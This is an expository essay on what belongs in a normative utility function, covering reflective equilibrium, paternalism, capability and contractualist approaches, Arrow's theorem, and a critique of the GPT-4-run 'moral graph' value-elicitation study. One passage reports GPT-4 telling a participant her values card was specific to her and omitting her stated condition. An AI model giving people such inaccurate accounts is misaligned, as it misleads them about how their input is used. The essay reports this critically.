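The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) reports the objection that what makes something else valuable need not be valuable itself. For example, a vaccine is valuable only because there is a disease, but the disease isn't valuable. Korsgaard replies that some principles are part of what it is to act at all, as providing shelter is part of what it is to be a house. Enoch objected in 2006 that this only raises the question of why anyone should care about being an agent in her sense. Even if Korsgaard is right, her argument shows at most that the man must respect his own capacity to choose. It doesn't show how much good the pills would do him, which is what a utility function needs.

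Most people would say that the man has a reason to take the pills, and Scanlon and Parfit can explain this more easily than Williams or Street can. That is some evidence for their view, but not very strong evidence, because we may be reacting to the real people he resembles, who are usually ill or in despair. Almost everyone else wants health and freedom from pain, so all these theories support counting them. So in most cases we can start to build a utility function without first deciding between the theories.

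### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls described a method that people with different theories of reasons can use. We begin with "considered judgements" about cases, made when we are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. We then look for principles that fit and explain these judgements. When a judgement conflicts with a principle, we can revise either. We aim for reflective equilibrium, in which the principles and judgements agree.

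If we keep our initial judgements almost unchanged, the result is a "narrow" equilibrium. Rawls preferred a "wide" one, which also takes account of rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology. Norman Daniels added that a background theory should have some support beyond the judgements it is meant to defend. For example, we can't defend the judgement that deception harms people by claiming that humans naturally seek the truth if our only evidence for that claim is that deception seems bad.

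An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* says that we can stop when we are no longer inclined to revise our judgements, principles and theories, because together they are the most credible we can find. But nobody can consider every principle and argument, so a new case or argument can always reopen the inquiry. Rawls, for example, compared his theory with only a few familiar rivals.

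### Do pleasant false beliefs lower a person's utility?

Harsanyi leaves the choice of what to include to each person's informed preferences. He presumes that people would give less weight to pleasures based on false information and would usually consider it undesirable to be mistaken about important facts. Someone who wants to include false beliefs in everyone's utility function needs a further argument, and could use reflective equilibrium to look for one.

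Suppose an elderly novelist enjoys the praise of her book club. In fact the members think her novels are dreadful, but she will never find out. We might start with three judgements:

- It would be better for her if the praise were sincere, even if she felt exactly the same.
- Telling her the truth now would make her life worse.
- Her neighbour, who enjoys the false belief that a duke once owned his house, is better off for his harmless pleasure.

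The simplest principle is that only how a life feels matters. It fits the last two judgements but not the first. A defender might say that we prefer sincere praise only because we suspect that the novelist will discover the truth. But if sincere praise still seems better when we remember that she never will, we have to reject either the judgement or the principle.

Another principle is that pleasures based on false beliefs are worth nothing. It fits the first judgement but not the other two, because it implies that the novelist would lose nothing of value if she learned the truth, and that the neighbour gains nothing from his belief.

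A third principle counts all pleasures but subtracts a penalty, *d*, when someone has a false belief about something important to her. The neighbour pays no penalty, because he doesn't much care who owned his house. For the novelist, we could also count real admiration as a good:

| Situation | Pleasure | Real admiration | Penalty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The praise is sincere | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
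| The praise is false and she never finds out | 8 | 0 | *d* | 8 − *d* |
| The praise is false and she learns the truth | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If telling her would make her life worse, 8 − *d* must be greater than 3, so *d* must be less than 5. But *d* could be zero, because the 4 points for admiration already make sincere praise rank higher. So our first judgement may show only that admiration is good, not that false beliefs are bad in themselves.

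To find out whether *d* is above zero, we need two lives that differ only in the belief. We could compare the deceived novelist with another whom nobody admires, who knows this and is sorry about it but gets enough pleasure from her garden to be just as happy overall. If the second novelist's life seems better, we have some reason to include a penalty, but if the lives seem equally good, we can leave it out.

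Evidence from psychology might change our minds about which considerations to include. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and many philosophers have taken our reluctance to use it as evidence that we care about more than how life feels. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students to suppose they were already in such a machine. When he told them nothing about the real life awaiting them outside, only about half wanted to leave. This suggests some of our reluctance comes from attachment to the life we already have, so the reluctance is weaker evidence than it seemed that false beliefs are bad in themselves.

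If we consider more cases and still find every value of *d* from 0 to 5 acceptable, we can stop there and rank one outcome above another only if it ranks higher for all of these values, as in Sen's intersection approach. Sincere praise ranks above false praise, which ranks above learning the truth. The deceived novelist and the gardener remain unranked if they tie when *d* is zero. This is less precise than using a single number, but our judgements don't support more precision.

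### Does the method just organise prejudice?

Brandt objected that holding a belief firmly doesn't make it credible, so a set of such beliefs could be perfectly coherent and still be fiction. The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pointed out that someone's confident judgement that we ought to kill people at random could meet Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement. Philosophical training isn't much protection against unreliable judgements either. In 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral examples affected professional philosophers' judgements, even when the philosophers were experts on the topic or had time to reflect.

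Prejudice of this kind could easily affect a utility function. Suppose everyone in a village believes that women's hunger matters less than men's. They might all be calm and sincere, and find a principle about the roles of men and women that fits their other judgements. Reflective equilibrium would then seem to support giving women's hunger less weight.

Defenders reply that this is a problem only for narrow equilibrium. Rawls's conditions already exclude the men's judgements if the men eat more because of the belief. The women gain nothing from it, so their judgements may pass, but wide equilibrium also requires considering how people adapt to deprivation and what hunger does to their bodies. In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Carl Knight (2006) defends a "radical" version, which stresses the value of considering other people's beliefs and seeking a balanced range of experiences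 that might change one's own. A villager who did this could come to reject the beliefs she began with.

Peter Singer argues that many of our moral intuitions are emotional responses that evolved in circumstances that no longer exist. Defenders answer that we can treat his argument as a background theory and revise our judgements accordingly. Singer objects that a method able to absorb every criticism in this way is close to empty. Joseph Raz complained that revising our judgements like this just takes us back to ordinary philosophical argument.

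According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Scanlon accepts much of this complaint, but points out that the method still doesn't let us declare in advance that one class of judgements is justified, or leave another class out. So we can't begin building a utility function by assuming that only informed preferences count. We have to compare that principle with our judgements about cases such as the man who refuses his medicine.

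Scanlon also denies that reaching equilibrium is enough to justify someone's conclusions. When two people reach different results, he thinks we should find where they diverged and ask who made the better decision. This seems the most honest defence of the method. The method can expose a prejudice that conflicts with other things a person believes or could learn, but not one that is consistent with all of these. Brandt's alternative has a similar weakness, since a cruel desire might survive any amount of vivid imagining.

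### The regress

The rules "include whatever survives reflective equilibrium" and "include only what the person would want if she were fully informed" are both claims about what ought to count. If we justify such a rule by another rule, someone can ask for a justification of that one too, and so on without end.

We can stop the regress by accepting some judgements without further argument (foundationalism), or we can let judgements and principles support one another (coherentism). Most philosophers interpret reflective equilibrium as coherentist. But it is also modestly foundationalist, because our considered judgements carry some weight from the start, even though we may later reject them.

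If the regress showed that we can't justify including anything in a utility function, it would also undermine science. Scientists can't defend their rules for assessing evidence without relying on some evidence, but we don't conclude that nobody knows the boiling point of water. Scientific theories can be tested by their predictions, but ethical principles face no equally clear test. This is a good reason to be less confident about what belongs in a utility function, but not to give up on justifying what we include. The regress does rule out neutrality, because no procedure can determine what belongs in the function unless somebody first takes a position on what ought to count.

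Preference-based methods also rest on a value judgment. Harsanyi says that a person's utility function *should* represent their informed preferences, and defends this partly by saying that any other standard would be a morally unacceptable imposition. He couldn't establish that by finding out what people prefer, because even if everyone wanted their own preferences to count, he would still have to assume that what they want matters.

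Harsanyi makes other ethical decisions too. He discards preferences he considers spurious, and he would exclude "external" preferences, which concern other people's lives, from the function that represents the good of society. A bigot's wish that his neighbours do badly would therefore not count, however well informed he was. Expected utility theory does not answer such questions, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out. Economists can avoid them only by sticking to prediction, the role that Gul and Pesendorfer defend.

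Harsanyi could reply that he makes only a few ethical judgements and then defers to each person, whereas someone who starts from a list of goods has to defend every item. Making fewer judgements is an advantage because it leaves less room for the prejudices of whoever constructs the function. But a mistake in a general rule affects everyone it covers. If informed preference is the wrong test, it may give the wrong ranking for the man who refuses his medicine, the woman who eats last, and the hungry man who wants to build a monument.

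Reflective equilibrium also suggests a possible form for the kind of argument Harsanyi couldn't imagine. We could show someone that his own judgements about other cases make better sense if a consideration counts. An observer who tried this with Peter would probably fail, because most people think finding history more interesting is a good reason to study it. She might do better with someone who thinks only informed preferences matter but also believes the man with the infection would be better off taking his pills. The man himself may share none of the judgements she would need, in which case she could be right that recovery would be better for him and still have no way to convince him.

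## Whose judgement settles the list

Even if the observer is right that recovery would be better for the man with the infection, she has no obvious right to make him take his pills. What is better for him and what others may do about it are separate questions, as they were with Broome's flood works. A government with a normative utility function must answer both, because someone must decide what goes into the function and officials will then use it to choose what to tax, fund or forbid.

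### Forcing people and refusing to help them

Harsanyi distinguishes two kinds of paternalism. Positive paternalism uses force to stop people from harming themselves. He thinks a democratic society can justify this only if the behaviour would do them "utterly intolerable damage" or seriously harm innocent bystanders. Negative paternalism means refusing to help people act against their own interests, for example by not buying an alcoholic another drink. He thinks we are generally free to practise it.

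What counts as damage depends on what is good for the person. For Harsanyi, people damage themselves by acting against their informed preferences. If Ron were about to take a drug that would kill him, thinking it would cure his pneumonia, Harsanyi could justify stopping him by force. The man with the infection knows what he is doing and wants his health to fail, so by this standard he isn't damaging himself. Someone who ranks recovery higher can say he is doing himself terrible damage, but she still needs a separate argument that this justifies force.

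Many policies fall between force and refusal. A tobacco tax leaves the smoker free to buy cigarettes but charges her more for them. An employer that makes savings plan A the default takes nothing from the worker, who can still choose plan B. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call this kind of steering libertarian paternalism, and say it should make people better off as judged by themselves. That standard limits the employer if the worker has a settled preference for A but never gets round to filling in forms. But if she would happily accept whichever plan was the default, the employer has no judgement of hers to follow and must rely on its own.

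Refusing help can also be a way of controlling people. If the village relief fund is the builder's only possible source of money, refusing to pay for stone stops him from building his monument as surely as a ban would. Harsanyi's distinction protects people much better when they can get help elsewhere.

### Reasons to value, or whatever people might want

Sen left the choice of which capabilities matter partly to public discussion. Sugden (2006), in *What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire*, compares this approach with John Stuart Mill's. Both writers thought that freedom is an important part of wellbeing and that people's desires can adapt to bad circumstances. According to Sugden, Sen thinks a person's wellbeing depends on being free to choose the things she has *reason* to want, and that citizens should work out together, through democratic politics, what those things are. Mill thinks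 she should be able to pursue whatever she happens to want, as long as the initial distribution is fair.

Sugden objects that Sen's approach moves authority from the person to the public. Suppose villagers debate and conclude that nobody has reason to want a monument to an obscure god. In the official ranking, the freedom to build one would then add nothing to a villager's wellbeing, however much he wanted to build it.

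Sugden instead values people's opportunity to get whatever they might want. In later work, including *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that having more options is in people's interest even if their preferences are inconsistent. Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on the display, has more opportunity in a cafeteria that sells both than in one that sells only fruit, and we can judge this without working out which he really prefers.

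This gives a simple way to rank sets of options. If *S* and *T* are two sets, *S* offers at least as much opportunity as *T* when it contains everything in *T*:

S ⊇ T.

If the villagers offer the builder only food or only stone, neither set of options contains the other, so neither offer ranks above the other. An offer of $500 ranks above both, because he could buy either with it. But this ranking doesn't help the villagers decide which of the two hungry men should get the cash, or whether to spend it on a shared well instead. Counting options wouldn't help either, since a choice among 40 washing powders would then outweigh a choice between two careers.

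Another difficulty is that the smoker might prefer the shop near her home to stop selling cigarettes, even though that would leave her with fewer options. Sugden has a good answer where she can join a treatment programme or bar herself from the shop. He could say that such an arrangement gives her an extra option, which lets her restrict herself without restricting anyone else.

Mozaffar Qizilbash defends Sen in *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* (2011). He accepts that society or theorists could use the approach to judge what is best for people and restrict their liberty. He thinks Sugden's criticism succeeds against a narrow reading of the approach, which Sen also criticises for leaving too little room for liberty, but has less force against a broader reading.

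One of Sen's examples shows what a concern for liberty could add. A young woman wants to go out for the evening, and her guardians order her to go out. She does what she would have chosen anyway, but they have still interfered with her freedom. Someone who looked only at where she spent the evening would miss this.

Qizilbash also replies to Sugden's use of Nussbaum as evidence. He argues that although Nussbaum has a fixed list of capabilities, she follows Mill in leaving people free to act on any desire as long as they don't harm others. So her list needn't give anyone permission to coerce the builder. He adds that both Sen and Nussbaum recognise the danger that people will apply their ideas illiberally.

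This is a good defence against the charge of coercion. It is a weaker answer to Sugden's complaint about authority, because a government that funds capabilities must still decide which ones deserve public money. Some critics add that Sen's democratic process can't make all these decisions. People who are starving or can't read are badly placed to take part in public discussion, so anyone who wants a fair discussion has to treat food and education as valuable before it begins.

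### Agreement among the people affected

A list might have more authority if the people it affects could agree to it. Sugden thinks economists should address citizens looking for arrangements that benefit them all, not a government that decides what is good for them.

Contractualists ask which principles people could justify to one another. Edelman and colleagues describe three versions of this test. Principles might have to serve everyone's self-interest, follow from a standpoint anyone could adopt, or, as Scanlon proposed, rest on reasons nobody could reasonably reject.

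Suppose the villagers consider a rule that the relief fund must pay for food before anything else. If they bargain from self-interest, a rich family that will never need the fund has no reason to support the rule, and a man with nothing to offer has little bargaining power. If they instead imagine not knowing which villager they will be, most would probably accept the rule, because anyone might go hungry and few people want monuments. This second method favours common wants over unusual ones.

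If the villagers ask what nobody could reasonably reject, the builder can object that he will lose his monument under the rule. But a hungry man could object to having no rule, because he might go without food. To decide whose objection is stronger, the villagers need to judge whether hunger matters more than the monument, which is what they were already arguing about. Scanlon's test gives them a fair way to compare objections, but they still have to make that judgement.

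People could also talk to one another and try to reach an actual agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend something like this for AI. They think an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them. This approach is more promising for a narrow role than for a whole life. Parents, pupils and teachers may agree that a tutoring program shouldn't do a child's homework, even if they disagree about what makes a life good.

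An agreement gives the people who made it a reason to follow it, but it may not show what is better for them. The farmers in Broome's example all opposed the flood works because each was too optimistic. Women who have always eaten last might agree to continue because they have adapted to it.

People also keep disagreeing after they have talked. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites Marcus Arvan's argument that disagreement about moral values persists among moral theorists as well as the public. Arvan uses this to help argue that nobody can reliably align language models with human values. Even if that conclusion is too strong, anyone who builds a single ranking for everyone has to deal with the disagreement.

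Voting is the obvious way, but it may not produce a ranking at all. Suppose the village can afford a clinic, a school or a shrine, and three groups of equal size rank them differently:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | clinic | school | shrine |
| Weavers | school | shrine | clinic |
| Fishers | shrine | clinic | school |

Two of the three groups prefer the clinic to the school, two prefer the school to the shrine, and two prefer the shrine to the clinic. The majority's ranking is circular, so no utility function represents it, although each group's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. In 1951 Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can always give a complete and transitive result while meeting a few modest conditions, such as not letting one person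 dictate the outcome. Sen concluded that we need more information about people than their rankings.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect some of this extra information. They asked people what they valued and how those values fitted together, in order to learn what a chatbot should consider when it answers difficult questions.

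They recruited 500 people representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl considering an abortion wanted to know what to do, a parent wanted a ten-year-old to do his homework, and a third user asked about the weapons that rioters used in the US on 6 January 2021. GPT-4 then interviewed the participants in a text chat about what the answer should take into account.

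Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, the researchers defined values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want one that is open and suits an intimate conversation. She cherishes only the intimacy, so only that counts as a value.

When a participant offered a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good it was meant to protect, about a time when the participant had lived by it, or about someone they admired. It then wrote a "values card" listing what the person pays attention to when acting on the value. "Honesty" could lead to several cards, because one person may watch for gaps in her evidence while another watches for words her listener might misunderstand. About 97% of participants completed a card, and the researchers had 85 cards after merging duplicates.

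The researchers compared the cards using short stories, written by GPT-4, about imaginary people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. The researchers defined "wiser" to mean that the new value made clear what had really mattered about the old one, or balanced it with other important values. If most people who judged a move said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old card to the new one for that context, such as advising someone in distress. The resulting network of 100 arrows is the moral graph.

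In the parenting case, participants agreed that someone who moved from instilling discipline to sparking curiosity had become wiser, because both aim to give a child a sense of achievement and sparking curiosity does this better. They didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because a parent who moved between those would be turning to a different concern.

The researchers picked out the leading values with PageRank, a method originally designed for ranking web pages. Suppose one arrow leads from card B to card A and another from A to card D. Imagine a reader who follows an arrow 85% of the time (a common setting) and otherwise jumps to a random card. If a card has no outgoing arrow, she always jumps. In the long run she spends 18% of her time on B, 34% on A and 47% on D. A and D each won one comparison, but D scores higher because it beat A, which had beaten B.

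These scores look like utilities, but they also depend on which comparisons people happened to make. If people judged a card H wiser than three other cards and never compared it with anything else, H would score higher than D. Nobody would have judged H wiser than D, and a few more comparisons could reverse the order without anyone changing their mind.

### What the participants thought of it

About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well. The researchers also showed people where their own card had ended up, between one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought its place was fair. About 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also ran two comparison exercises, each with 300 people voting on written statements, and the moral graph got better ratings on every relevant question.

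These figures are impressive for a process that took about 15 minutes and included a question about abortion. They show that people accepted the result, which matters for its authority, but they are weaker evidence that the leading values are wise, because people can be happy with a process that reaches a bad answer.

In 60 conversations about abortion, participants mentioned having had or considered one. Their most common card was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22% of those conversations. As more people's judgements came in, this card rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly when ranked by direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that their method can find expertise without choosing experts in advance. The evidence is only one card on one question, and their interpretation assumes that the card most common among people with experience of a problem is the expert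 one.

The researchers also checked whether values carried over to new situations. People endorsed cards written for other questions 38.3% of the time and cards written for their own 38.2% of the time. This may mean that the values apply widely, or that the cards were too general to fit one question better than another.

The graph contained one small cycle, and the researchers ignored the arrows in it. They also left out conflicts they couldn't resolve, about 4% of the time. Leaving a pair unranked is reasonable if neither value is wiser, but it means the method avoids persistent disagreement instead of settling it. They acknowledge having no answer to conflicts in which one side must lose, and suggest voting or building separate models for different groups.

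The interview may also change what people are trying to say. One woman first said that the girl shouldn't have an abortion because it would be murder. After several questions, GPT-4 gave her a card with the instruction that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians only, because she thought other religions were false and couldn't encourage anyone to follow them. GPT-4 told her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users, although the study was collecting values to guide a chatbot's answers in general. She repeated at the end that she agreed "only with fellow Christians", but the card didn't include that condition.

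Klingefjord and colleagues present this conversation as a success because it led from an ideological statement to a more personal value. But the woman believed that her religion was true, and the card turned this into a belief that people should follow whatever religion they have. A chatbot that serves people of all faiths may need such a principle, but the argument for it is about how people with different religions should live together. That argument can't rest on the claim that this woman already held the principle.

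### Is "wiser" a stated preference one level up?

The arrows in the moral graph come from answers to a survey question, but that alone doesn't make them stated preferences about values, just as having to ask a doctor for her diagnosis doesn't make it a preference. Unlike an ordinary preference survey, the question didn't ask participants what they wanted for themselves, and someone can judge that another person's value is wiser than her own.

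A test can show that a doctor has made a mistake, but when most participants say that a move is a gain in wisdom, the researchers draw the arrow, and only different answers can remove it. Suppose a village where women eat last made its own graph, and GPT-4 wrote a story about a woman who stops resenting her small portion and finds peace in serving her family. If most villagers thought she had become wiser, the graph would rank sacrifice above fair shares. Someone using reflective equilibrium could ask how the villagers came to think so and what hunger was doing to the woman's body.

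The judgements may also depend on how the question is asked, as in preference reversals. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some people may have been responding to a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more work on how far a convincing story can sway people. One check would be to write equally persuasive stories in both directions and see whether people still favoured the same value.

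The participants were judging what is wiser rather than reporting what they wanted, but the researchers counted those judgements much as an economist would count stated preferences. The result is useful evidence for a normative utility function. To treat it as the final ranking, we would need a reason to think the majority is right, or an argument that it is entitled to decide even when it is wrong.

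### Structured models of value

Lowe, Klingefjord and Edelman also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which argues that anyone who corrects preferences for ignorance or error has to bring in values from outside. Edelman and colleagues add that even asking about preferences requires a theory of value. There are infinitely many pairs of options, so an interviewer has to choose which to ask about. To learn whether someone values integrity, she might ask about telling a hurtful truth or keeping a promise under pressure, but she already needs some idea of what integrity is to think of those questions.

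"Full-Stack Alignment" argues that writing values down in ordinary language is not enough. An AI system told to "be helpful" could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers, and the instruction doesn't show which is right. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which also represent how values relate to one another and what justifies them. The moral graph is one of its main examples.

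A thick model needs some way to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues describe several:

- A value can have the right subject or form. For example, it may have to be part of living well, which would exclude a merely instrumental aim such as acquiring wealth.
- It can have the right connection to practice, perhaps because people formed it while dealing with a real moral problem, or because a community accepts it.
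- It can pass a basic test of fitness, such as being useful from many points of view or justifiable to everyone affected.
- It can improve on an earlier value. If honesty and tact conflict, respect for the listener might explain when each should come first.

They compare these criteria to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences without telling them what to say. But the criteria can affect the content too. Harsanyi points out that people often come to value something for its own sake after first wanting it as a means, as when an engineering student who needs mathematics for his work begins to enjoy it. He says the same can happen with making money, and thinks people who put it at the centre of their lives may be going against their real interests. If a man has come to care about his fortune for its own sake, someone must decide whether it is now part of his living well or whether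 he has confused a means with an end, because a rule about form can't settle the question.

The other criteria raise similar questions. The village's custom of feeding women last is firmly connected to practice, since everyone follows it. To reject it, we would have to say that the women could reasonably object, or that a rule of equal shares corrects an error. Both replies seem right, but both rely on the judgement that women's hunger matters as much as men's. So Edelman and colleagues' charge against corrected preferences also applies to their own criteria.

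They have a partial defence, because they openly take a stance on what values are and object partly to economists treating preferences as neutral when they aren't. As the regress of rules for including considerations showed, no method is neutral, so it makes more sense to compare the assumptions behind thick models with those behind the alternatives than to reject thick models just for making assumptions. Telling Ron which drug treats pneumonia requires very few assumptions, but deciding that a woman's belief in the truth of her religion is an ideological statement and not a value requires many more, and people of her faith could reasonably want a say in that decision.

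A 2026 study by Smart and colleagues gives some support to the complaint about preferences. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. They chose the papers by starting from four well-known ones and looking at later work that cited them. Those four are largely about training AI systems on human feedback, so the sample may overstate how common the reliance on preferences is.

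Smart and colleagues also warn that researchers are increasingly using AI models in place of people to train and evaluate other models, which could leave people with fewer ways to contest the values built into those models. The same concern applies to the moral graph, where GPT-4 conducted the interviews and wrote the cards and stories. Participants could edit their cards, but they couldn't change the definition of a value or the meaning of "wiser". If the graph's authority is supposed to come from people's agreement, they need to be able to challenge those definitions too.
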